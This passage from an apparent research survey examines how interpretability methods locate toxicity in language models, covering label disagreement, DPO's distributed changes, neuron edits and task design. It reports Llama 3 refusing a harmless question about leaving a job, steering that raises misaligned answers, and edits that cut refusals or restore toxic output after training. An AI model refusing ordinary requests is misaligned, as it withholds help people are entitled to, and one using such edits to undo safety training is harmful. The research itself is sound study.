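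A labeller's mistakes can also follow a pattern that circuit analysis would detect. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku also flagged a friendly recommendation to read an article, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". A researcher who sorted prompts with these labels could find a circuit that partly responds to second-person address.

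Results from tools made by the same company can differ just as much. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested several detectors on posts by fans of otome games, a genre of romance game. OpenAI's Moderation API detected 12% of the toxic posts, GPT-4o 40% and GPT-4o mini 72%. Perspective detected 58%.

Annotators agree more on some material. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators judged whether 158 segments of Punjabi songs were toxic and reached a kappa of 0.65, using a version of kappa for more than two people. They agreed less on how severe the toxicity was (0.57). A team could therefore set its own definition of toxicity and apply it fairly consistently, but its circuit would then explain toxicity only as that team defined it.

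### 2. Avoidance has no right answer

In the IOI sentence, "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong. But a model given "My neighbour blocked my drive again. He is such a" avoids toxicity if it continues with "nuisance", "pain", "lovely man" or a full stop. The greater-than task also has many right answers, but they form a short list whose probabilities researchers can add up. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{94}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, and almost none are toxic.

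The usual circuit tests don't work for avoiding toxic text, because a damaged model also avoids it. A model that only ever writes "the" never writes anything toxic. The sufficiency score, which runs from 0 for the fully corrupted model to 1 for the intact one, is only useful if the two models perform very differently. Suppose the intact model writes non-toxic text on 99% of prompts and the fully corrupted one on 98%. The whole scale then covers a single percentage point. A circuit that writes non-toxic text on 98.5% of prompts scores 0.5, and one that does so on 97.5% scores −0.5, although they differ by only ten continuations in 1,000 prompts.

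Researchers can get a usable score by comparing two words, such as "nuisance" and "idiot". This is a good task, but it only tests a choice between two nouns, and a model could pass it while being abusive in other ways.

### 3. Toxicity belongs to a passage, but patching usually reads one token

The sentence "I hope you get everything you deserve" is kind in a birthday card and hostile at the end of a quarrel. No word in it is toxic, so there is no obvious token at which to measure a logit.

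People's ratings change when they can see the context. Yue and Vance compared ratings of about 9,900 replies from two groups, one that saw only the reply and one that also saw the comment it answered. Replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely to be rated toxic as replies to other comments in the first group, and 3.36 times as likely in the second. Raters can still disagree when they have context, though. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators judged comments within their conversations, and their answers matched exactly on between 34% and 82% of comments. In most of the disagreements, they accepted that the other reading was also valid.

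*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability studies single-token answers, and describes two ways to study longer ones. Next-token patching measures a patch's effect on each token of an expected answer. Joint-token patching measures the effect on the model's distribution over whole answers. Avoiding toxic text has no expected answer, which next-token patching needs. Joint-token patching has to account for all possible continuations, which in practice means sampling some of them. But once a patch changes an early word in a sample, the patched and unpatched runs contain different sentences, and their token positions no longer correspond.

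Averaging activations over a whole reply removes the need to choose which token to study, but it discards where in the reply the toxicity arose. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains probes on a model's activations averaged over a reply of up to 64 tokens, which gives one vector per layer. The labels come from an automatic classifier, so the probe also learns that classifier's definition of toxicity.

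### 4. Different kinds of toxic text may need different circuits

Threats, slurs, insults and sexual remarks have little in common linguistically. A threat describes something that might happen, while a slur can be a single memorised word. If a model produces these kinds of text in different ways, a dataset containing all of them will mix several circuits.

When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with questions about boxes, for example, the search mostly just joined the two tasks' separate circuits together. Of the edges in the combined circuit, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 2% to neither.

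The mixture would probably be uneven as well. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models produce insults, profanity and sexual content more often than threats or attacks on someone's identity. A circuit found from a model's own toxic output could therefore describe swearing quite well but have almost nothing to do with threats, and this gap would hardly change the average score.

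There is some evidence that models represent different kinds of harm differently. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed a "harmfulness direction" for each category of harm by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen2-7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories.

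They then asked the model whether requests from this category were harmful, while pushing its activations against one of the directions. The model answered "No" every time with the category's own direction, but only 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning. The direction for adult content also produced "No" every time, so the model's groupings need not match the ones people would draw. This evidence is indirect because the test used requests for harmful help rather than toxic passages.

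*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reduces toxic output by steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. In all three models tested, a method that allowed for several clusters within the concept of toxicity reduced toxic output more than one that applied a single mapping. This is consistent with toxicity involving several mechanisms, although a more flexible method might do better even if there were only one.

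### 5. A model can avoid toxic text in several ways

The replies in this table are typical ones, and any toxicity classifier ought to give all four a low score.

| Prompt | Reply | Why there is nothing toxic in it |
|---|---|---|
| "The recipe needs two eggs and a cup of" | "flour" | No toxic word was ever likely |
| "My neighbour blocked my drive again. He is such a" | "nuisance" | A milder word beat an insult |
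| "Write a joke that humiliates my colleague." | A refusal | The model treated the request as harmful and declined |
| "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?" | A refusal | The model declined although the request is harmless |

The last prompt is a real case from Zhao and colleagues, in which Llama 3 first refused, then suggested a career counsellor. Patching on a dataset of all four would average over ordinary prediction, word choice, the recognition of harm and the decision to refuse.

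Zhao and colleagues separated recognising harm from refusing inside three chat models. A chat model's input has a few marker tokens after the user's request. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last marker token, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Harmful requests that the model answered still grouped with other harmful requests at the earlier position. Removing the markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

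They also tested whether the two signals have different effects. They asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm, a question it would normally answer with "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A researcher who traces refusals therefore may not be studying how the model recognises harm, and neither mechanism explains the flour.

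### Could the model have a clearer concept than people do?

A vague word can still correspond to a precise mechanism. People disagree about who counts as tall, but height is a single number. A model might likewise have one compact signal for toxicity, with people disagreeing only about what level is too high.

HateXplain offers some support for this. Its annotators also marked the words that led them to their label. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58.2% had marked sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some had marked exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

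In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on model internals for 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. The 55 directions lay mostly in a low-dimensional space, and steering along its main direction nearly eliminated harmful output with little loss of usefulness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a single sparse autoencoder feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and strengthening it made the model behave badly in general. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open models. This raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%, and it could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal.

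But a feature for villains' speech is not quite a feature for toxicity, and other attempts to find one have failed. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) looked for a toxicity direction using ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Removing one candidate direction made the model's output unintelligible. Removing another stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still did not write toxic text, so that direction may have had more to do with refusal than with toxicity. These results don't rule out a toxicity direction.

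A probe that predicts toxicity labels accurately would not be enough to settle the question. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* explains, probes can find only concepts that someone has defined well enough to label, and they detect correlations that the model may not use. More convincing evidence would come from a signal that passes these tests:

- A direction found from insults also picks out threats and slurs, and it still works with labels from a different group of raters.
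- It stays low for friendly swearing and polite advice addressed to "you", and rises for a threat in courteous language.
- Strengthening it makes the text more toxic and weakening it makes the text less so, while the text stays fluent. A random direction of the same length has no such effect.
- Weakening it reduces toxicity without making the model refuse more often.

Researchers could then use the strength of that signal at a chosen token as the score for patching, and trace which components write it.

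## What studies of toxicity inside models have found

Researchers began looking for toxicity inside language models before anyone had found a signal that passes such tests. They mostly defined toxicity by a classifier's score and searched for a small part of the model that affects that score. Several teams found such a part and called toxicity localised, but they meant different things by "localised", and none found a full circuit.

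### Removing a few connections

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023), an early attempt, represents GPT-2 small as a graph whose 158 nodes are the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, plus the input and the output. It treats each head as a single node, so the graph has 11,611 edges, fewer than the roughly 32,000 that ACDC searched.

Li and his co-authors wanted to remove as few edges as possible while making toxic text unlikely. For toxic examples they used posts from a 4chan message board that Perspective scored above 0.9, and for ordinary text they used 10,000 samples from web pages. They gave each edge a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, so that the component at its far end received

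$$w\,a + (1-w)\,\bar{a}$$

where $a$ is the normal signal and $\bar{a}$ is a replacement, either zero or an average. They then adjusted all the weights to keep the model's loss low on ordinary text and raise it on the toxic posts, with a penalty that kept the number of removed edges small. At the end they rounded each weight to 0 or 1.

The search removed 12 edges when the replacement was zero. On toxic prompts, the average Detoxify score of the model's continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.328. On the worst prompts, where the intact model's continuation had scored above 0.9, the average fell from 0.944 to 0.567. The loss on ordinary text barely changed, rising from 4.264 to 4.280. A search that used averages instead of zero removed 84 edges and lowered the two toxicity scores to 0.280 and 0.441.

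The fall on the worst prompts may be exaggerated. If the model chose its words partly at random, some prompts passed 0.9 by chance and would have scored lower on a second try even without any edit. The average over all toxic prompts doesn't have this problem.

The edited model writes less toxic text, but it predicts toxic text written by people about as well as before, even though the search was designed to make those predictions worse. Removing 12 edges raised the loss on such text from 4.954 to 5.027, which makes a typical token about 7% less likely. With 84 edges removed, the loss was 4.895, slightly lower than the original model's.

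Li and colleagues point out that they were looking for a cut through a circuit, not the circuit itself. A cut only has to interrupt the computation somewhere, and there may be many places to do so, so finding one doesn't establish where the computation starts. By contrast, a circuit has to be sufficient to produce the behaviour on its own. A model that kept only those 12 edges and lost the other 11,599 could not write toxic text, or any other text.

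Removing an edge may also reduce toxicity even if the edge carried nothing toxic. The paper acknowledges that many components never normally output zero, so a zero can act as a strong and unusual signal to the next component. Some of the 12 edits could therefore work by pushing the model towards other words.

### What preference training changes

Developers usually make models less toxic by training them, so another approach is to compare a model before and after this training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. DPO makes the preferred continuation more likely relative to the other and discourages the model from diverging far from a frozen copy of the original model.

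They studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons in each. The output of an MLP block is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $v_i$. The neuron adds $v_i$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $m_i$. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. A value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely, so researchers can list the words that each neuron promotes.

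To find toxic neurons, Lee and co-workers trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The probe took the final layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, as input and classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. They picked the 128 value vectors that were closest in direction to the probe. These vectors specialise to some extent. One promotes swear words, another "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

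They tested these vectors on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw very toxic continuations. As the model wrote, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the final layer. The average Perspective score was 0.453 without any change, 0.305 after subtracting the value vector of a single neuron in layer 19, 0.245 after subtracting the probe's direction, and 0.208 after DPO.

The experiment subtracted this neuron's vector at every step, even when the neuron was inactive, instead of removing the neuron. This also counteracted anything else in the model that pushed the same way. The result shows that the direction matters for toxic text, but not how much the neuron normally contributes to it, so we can't conclude that this one neuron causes about a third of the model's toxicity.

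DPO barely changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. The toxic neurons fired less strongly after training because small changes in earlier layers moved the residual stream away from the region where they respond.

The earlier changes are spread over many neurons and work indirectly. Most MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium are inactive on a given prompt, but their activations are slightly negative instead of exactly zero. DPO moved many of these neurons' value vectors opposite to the direction the residual stream needed to move. The negative activations reverse that change, so each neuron pushed the stream slightly in the needed direction.

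To show that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven of them by ten in the DPO-trained model. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This shows that a few neurons are enough to make the trained model toxic again. But with keys ten times as long, these neurons respond far more strongly than they did in the original model, so the experiment doesn't show that the original toxicity came mainly from those seven.

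On this account, a few neurons promote toxic words, and DPO avoids them through a change that is spread out. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested how much of DPO's effect goes through the toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. Then, in each original model, they replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their averages after DPO. If DPO works mainly by quietening the toxic neurons, replacing the activations of those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect.

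Patching the 256 neurons in each model that best matched a toxicity probe reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The test used the same 1,199 prompts, this time scored with Detoxify. Lee's explanation therefore covers only about a quarter of the effect in the model it came from, and less in the others.

To find the rest, they measured each neuron's contribution along the toxicity direction, which is $m_i\,(v_i \cdot u)$, where $u$ is the probe's direction with length 1. DPO hardly changes the value vectors, so the contribution falls mainly in two ways. Either the activation drops in a neuron whose value vector points towards toxicity, or it rises in a neuron whose value vector points away. They split both kinds according to whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gave four groups. They then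 patched the groups one after another. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Change to the original model | Toxicity score | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0% |
| Patch the 7 neurons that clearly promote toxic words | 0.491 | 2% |
| Patch the 256 neurons closest to the probe | 0.488 | 3% |
| Patch the group pointing towards toxicity, with positive activations | 0.488 | 3% |
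| Add the group pointing away, with negative activations | 0.465 | 12% |
| Add the group pointing towards toxicity, with negative activations | 0.391 | 41% |
| Add the group pointing away, with positive activations | 0.278 | 85% |
| Full DPO training | 0.241 | 100% |

The last column is the fall in the score divided by DPO's fall. For the 256 neurons, that is $(0.496-0.488)/(0.496-0.241) \approx 0.03$. The group in the next row has about 61,000 neurons but lowers the score no more than those 256 do. The patch comes close to DPO only when it covers all four groups, which contain about 240,000 neurons, just over half of those in the MLP blocks. The groups may also interact, so the gain from adding each one can depend on the order and doesn't measure that group's importance.

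In GPT-2 medium and Mistral, patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did. This can happen because the groups include only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell under DPO. In every model, DPO also raised the contribution of 42% to 48% of the neurons, and the patch leaves those out. Patching only the neurons whose contribution had risen made the models more toxic, with Llama's score rising to 0.536. The patch's effect therefore depends on the direction of the shifts and doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

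The four groups would appear in any model, because any neuron points either towards toxicity or away from it and has either a positive or a negative activation. Across all neurons, the change in activation had almost no correlation with how closely the neuron matched the probe (0.004 at most), and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random. DPO's effect seems to be what remains after a very large number of small shifts mostly cancel out.

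Small changes to many neurons can have a large combined effect if they all act in the same direction. Suppose 250,000 neurons each shift the residual stream by the same small amount along one line. If the direction of each shift is random, the total is typically about 500 times a single shift, because the total of random steps grows with the square root of their number. If all the shifts are in the same direction, the total is 250,000 times a single shift. Yang and colleagues used this effect in a method that needs no training. They changed the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1% each, lowering those that point towards toxicity and raising those that point away. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, though the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real ones somewhat less well than after DPO.

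Their grouping of neurons depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. In GPT-2 medium, they also tried three directions, which roughly correspond to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another, so most neurons no longer belonged to a clear group.

The experiment shows that DPO's effect is distributed, but it is weaker evidence about where toxic text came from before DPO. The patch sets neurons to their values after DPO rather than switching them off. If a neuron matters a great deal for toxic text but DPO barely changes it, the patch barely changes it too, and the neuron looks unimportant.

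Another training method makes far more concentrated changes to the model. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained models so that a small classifier could not tell their internal states on toxic continuations from those on harmless ones. On a sample prompt in GPT-2 small, this changed the later layers a lot, almost entirely at the toxic words. DPO made smaller changes, spread over more layers and words. The new method's changes also spread out when its classifier read averages over several tokens instead of single tokens.

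They also found that both methods changed neutral neurons less than those most closely aligned with the toxicity direction or most opposed to it. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation in the earlier study, because a correlation between signed quantities doesn't capture large changes if their direction is unpredictable.

Lee and colleagues had guessed that DPO spreads its changes because it penalises drifting from the original model. The newer method has a similar penalty, though only on harmless text, so such a penalty doesn't always lead to widespread changes. The two methods can make the same model less toxic by changing it in very different places, so the location of a training change is a poor guide to where the model computes the behaviour.

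### Comparing activations on toxic and neutral prompts

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, looked for toxicity in models as they are, without comparing them before and after training. They studied five models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. For each one, they ran 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts, averaged the activations of every attention and MLP block over each set, and scored a block in layer $\ell$ by the total size of the difference:

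$$S^\ell = \sum_i \left|\mu^\ell_{\text{toxic},i} - \mu^\ell_{\text{neutral},i}\right|$$

Here $\mu^\ell_{\text{toxic},i}$ is the average of the block's $i$-th activation on the toxic prompts. They then weakened the highest-scoring blocks while the model wrote.

They tried a second method, which uses gradients to pick layers and then makes a small permanent edit to the weights. The gradients measure how strongly each layer affects the model's confidence in its next word, and the method picks layers where this effect is larger on toxic text than on neutral text. This calculation doesn't measure whether the next word is toxic.

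The highest-scoring places differed from model to model:

| Model | Method | Where the scores were highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Activations | MLP blocks in layers 1 to 5 |
| Phi-2 | Activations | Both kinds of block in early layers, MLP blocks in late ones |
| Gemma-2-2B | Activations | Both kinds of block in early layers, attention in late ones |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Gradients | Both kinds of block, mostly in layers 0 to 6 |
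| Llama-3.2-3B | Gradients | Both kinds of block in layers 19 to 23 |

Some of this variation may come from the methods and prompts, which also differed between the rows. A block with larger activations overall can get a higher activation score even if toxicity affects it no more than other blocks. Dividing each difference by how much that activation normally varies would correct for this.

Beniwal and Singh also report that a small set of neurons accounts for much of the difference within the high-scoring MLP layers of Qwen2.5. They defined toxic neurons as the 10% with the largest differences and calculated their share of the total. That share would be about 26% even if the differences were pure noise from a bell curve, so only a share well above 26% would suggest that a few neurons are special.

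Editing the weights of MLP blocks usually reduced toxicity. In Llama-3.2-3B, a moderate edit to five layers lowered the share of replies that the safety classifier PolyGuard flagged from 37.8% to 32.2%. Editing attention weights raised the share by 3.6 percentage points in Llama and 4.6 in TinyLlama, but another classifier, Llama Guard, rated these edits as an improvement. Beniwal and Singh suspect that the attention edits made the models refuse more often and that PolyGuard penalises refusals, in which case the increase may not reflect more toxic text.

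The strongest edit to Llama cut the share of replies flagged by both classifiers to zero, but only because the model had stopped producing coherent text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 22 to 9,297. The same strength of edit also made Gemma-2-2B incoherent, but the share of its replies flagged by PolyGuard rose by 21 percentage points. A rise or fall in a toxicity score is meaningless when the model is incoherent.

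Beniwal and Singh suggest in their conclusion that toxic knowledge is "localized rather than distributed", since larger models responded better to targeted edits. This seems to conflict with their earlier finding that toxicity is "distributed across both attention and MLP components" and hard to locate precisely. Five models from different families are also too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences between them.

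These statements are compatible if toxicity involves both kinds of block but only in a narrow band of layers. Even then, five layers are about a fifth of TinyLlama or Llama-3.2-3B. The search also returns the top five layers whether or not they stand out from the rest, so the number isn't evidence of localisation.

A deeper problem is that a difference in activations is only a correlation. Consider a made-up model with two neurons that feed the logit of an insult:

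| Neuron | Activation on neutral prompts | Activation on toxic prompts | Effect on the insult's logit per unit | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

Ranking the two neurons by activation difference puts neuron A far above neuron B, whose activation hardly changes. This order is wrong, because neuron B is entirely responsible for the insult and neuron A has no effect on it. Neuron A might respond to swearing in the prompt and pass this on to a part of the model that tracks the writer's style.

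Toxic prompts also differ from neutral ones in topic, vocabulary and tone, and any of these can change the activations. Beniwal and Singh partly controlled for these differences by using ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites of the same content. But pairing doesn't separate the activations involved in reading toxic text from those involved in writing it. A model that politely declined every abusive request would still process the abuse, so its activations would differ just as clearly between toxic and polite prompts.

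In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to explain which conclusions each kind of evidence supports. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, refusal can be read from that layer, but an earlier layer could be responsible for both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

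Probes can also pick up correlations that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this by splitting activations into sparse autoencoder features and removing different sets of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

Studies that use causal language don't always provide causal evidence. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for attention heads that are necessary and sufficient for toxicity. They ranked heads by the probability that toxicity would appear with a given head activity and disappear without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same run, so they estimated a lower bound on this probability from recorded activations, using a statistical model that tries to account for influences the heads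 share. Steering the chosen heads reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the methods they compared it with. But they don't claim to have identified the model's full causal structure, and they considered only attention heads, so their result can't contradict the studies that found toxic MLP neurons.

### A direction, a cut and a circuit

These studies seem to disagree about whether toxicity is localised, but much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each one found.

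| Finding | What it is | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | A vector along which activations vary with toxicity | A probe reads it, and steering along it changes the text | Which components write the signal and which ones use it |
| Cut | A set of parts whose removal weakens toxic output | The score falls when they are removed | How the rest of the model produces the behaviour |
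| Circuit | The parts that together carry out the behaviour | They reproduce it alone, and removing them damages it | Whether it covers other kinds of toxic text |

All three can exist in one model and have very different sizes. In a hypothetical model, 1,000 neurons each add 0.004 along a toxicity direction, for a total of 4. A single late neuron takes this total as input and raises the logit of an insult by the amount the total exceeds 2, which here is also 2.

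A probe can read the signal from one direction, and subtracting 2 along that direction removes the insult's gain. Removing the late neuron alone has the same effect, as does halving the output of all 1,000 early neurons, which is roughly how DPO's small shifts work. But a circuit that keeps 85% of the effect has to raise the logit by 1.7. The signal must then reach 3.7, which takes 925 of the early neurons as well as the late one, so the mechanism is distributed even though its signal lies in one direction and removing one neuron blocks it.

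Toxicity in GPT-2 seems to be partly localised. Lee and colleagues found a direction that represents it and neurons that can switch toxic output back on, and Li and colleagues found a small set of edges whose removal reduces toxic output. In the larger models that Yang and colleagues tested, no comparably small group of neurons accounted for much of DPO's effect. A small set of other components could still do so, for instance in attention, which their patching didn't cover.

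Sparse autoencoder features show a similar gap between the effects of steering a concept and removing one of its parts. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), setting a feature for toxic concepts to zero lowered toxicity by about 0.11 in GPT-2 and 0.05 in Gemma. Steering at layer 20 lowered toxicity by 0.06 to 0.19 in a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, from a starting score of 0.31. Setting a feature to zero removes only that feature's contribution, whereas steering can also counteract other sources of the same signal.

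The earlier warning about inferring a location from a successful edit also applies to small edits. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* shows this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The researchers used probes to choose 16 heads. Steering these with a simple method worked much better than steering 16 random heads. But when the researchers used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five of them each matched that result alone.

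Toxicity may behave differently, but studies that edit it need the same control. Anyone who reports a toxic layer or neuron should make an equally well-tuned edit at random places and show that it works less well. To claim a circuit, they must also keep only the proposed parts and check that the model still produces the toxic text. None of the four main studies here ran this second test.

That check needs a narrower task than "toxic text", and Lee and colleagues nearly had one. They collected 295 prompts for which GPT-2 medium's next token was the same swear word, and tracked that word's probability from layer to layer. The largest increases all came from MLP blocks, and DPO made the word much less likely. One of their prompts ends with "she's full of", after which the model also gives some probability to "it" and "herself". Researchers could use a harmless alternative like these and a matched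 comparison prompt to measure a logit difference and search for the circuit behind that one choice of word.

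## Cutting a broad concept into tasks that can be studied

The 295 swear-word prompts that Lee and colleagues collected cover one word in one model. Someone who found the circuit behind that word would know something about toxic text, but how much would depend on why they picked it and what they tested afterwards. A researcher can get from a broad concept to a usable task in seven steps:

1. Decide which part of the concept matters, and for what purpose.
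2. Split that part by kind of content, by stage of processing and by position in the output, until one piece has a clear right and wrong outcome.
3. Write matched prompts that differ in that piece and in as little else as possible.
4. Choose a target to measure, either a decision between two tokens or the strength of an internal direction.
5. Look for shortcuts, using prompts on which the intended rule and a simpler rule disagree.
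6. Check that when the score on this sub-task changes, the broad behaviour changes too.
7. Write down what was left out.

### Splitting the concept

Which part to study depends on the purpose. A company whose chatbot insults customers needs to know about insults, while a forum worried about violence needs to know about threats. If several parts would serve the purpose, it makes sense to start with one that people agree on. Sycophancy (excessive agreement with users or flattery of them) is as vague as toxicity. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), experts disagree about many behaviours that might count as sycophantic, but unwarranted praise is among those they recognise most consistently.

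Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, split sycophancy into agreement and praise. A model that agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 shows sycophantic agreement, while one that agrees that 18 − 12 = 6 shows genuine agreement, which they studied as a comparison. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is right. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy.

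For each of the three behaviours, they computed a direction from the difference in average activations. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). They became somewhat more similar from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of its two side effects averaged 1.0 point.

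Being able to steer a broad concept with a single direction is poor evidence that the concept has only one part. Other researchers had already steered sycophancy this way, but Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each of them, so it can shift them all at once.

Splitting by stage separates recognising something, deciding what to do about it and choosing the words. Zhao and colleagues did this when they found harmfulness and refusal at different tokens of the same input. Studying insults this way needs separate measurements of whether the model represents a sentence as hostile, whether it then settles on a hostile or a calm reply, and whether it then picks "idiot" over some other noun.

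Splitting by position means choosing which token to measure at, and the obvious token may not be the only one that matters. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment. Removing it eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real film reviews. Removing it only at commas eliminated 36%, nearly half as much. The model's activations at a comma summarise the sentiment of the words before it, even though the comma itself has none, so a researcher who looked only at emotional words would have missed this effect.

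### Matched prompts and a target

The rules for corrupted prompts also apply to broad concepts, but they are harder to follow because much else varies with the concept. Angry text differs from friendly text in topic, vocabulary and length. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with pairs that describe the same event but differ in sentiment, and it varies usage separately. It uses this design because the single sentiment direction found in earlier work may not capture the whole concept.

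The target of a circuit analysis can be a choice between two tokens or a direction in the model's activations. The token choice is easy to check because it is part of the model's output, but it covers only one word. A direction can be used to track a concept through a long reply for which no single token is right, though causal tests are needed first to show that the direction affects the model's behaviour.

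### A worked example with a mild insult

Suppose the researcher wants to study insults aimed at the person the model is addressing. They choose the wording stage and compare " idiot" with " artist" as the next token after "You are such an". Both words fit the grammar, and the researcher checks that each is a single token. The prompt starts with a sentence about a painting so that "artist" makes sense in either context. The logits in this table are invented.

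| Sentence before "You are such an" | Logit of " idiot" | Logit of " artist" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You ruined my painting." | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| "You fixed my painting." | 11 | 13 | −2 |

After the hostile sentence, "idiot" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "artist", and after the friendly one it is the other way round. Neither difference means much alone, because it partly reflects how common the two words are after "such an". Subtracting one from the other cancels this:

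$$D = d_{\text{hostile}} - d_{\text{friendly}} = 2 - (-2) = 4$$

The researcher can patch activations from the hostile prompt into the friendly one. If patching a head moves the difference from −2 to −1, that head restores a quarter of the gap. The researcher can also look at the full stop after "painting" for a signal that the sentence is hostile, and trace how that signal reaches the choice of noun at "an".

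This task is about producing an insult. To study avoidance, the researcher needs a model that follows instructions and two equally hostile prompts. Both could contain "You ruined my painting", with one beginning "Stay polite" and the other "Stay brief". If the difference is 2 with "brief" and −1 with "polite", the gap of 3 comes from the instruction, since the hostility is the same in both prompts. Patching would then find components that hold an insult back, which may not be the ones that suggest it.

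### How a shortcut could pass the test

A model might get the first two prompts right without representing who did what to whom. The word "ruined" often appears near insults in ordinary text, so the model could make "idiot" more likely whenever "ruined" occurs. It could also use only the last verb. The researcher can detect both shortcuts with sentences that use the same words in a different order. The table gives invented logit differences for three hypothetical models.

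| Sentence before "You are such an" | Hostile or friendly? | Model that tracks who did what | Model that reacts to words | Model that uses the last verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You ruined my painting." | Hostile | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "You fixed my painting." | Friendly | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| "Tom fixed my painting and you ruined it." | Hostile | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| "Tom ruined my painting and you fixed it." | Friendly | −1.7 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
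| "You ruined my painting and Tom fixed it." | Hostile | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| "You fixed my painting and Tom ruined it." | Friendly | −1.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

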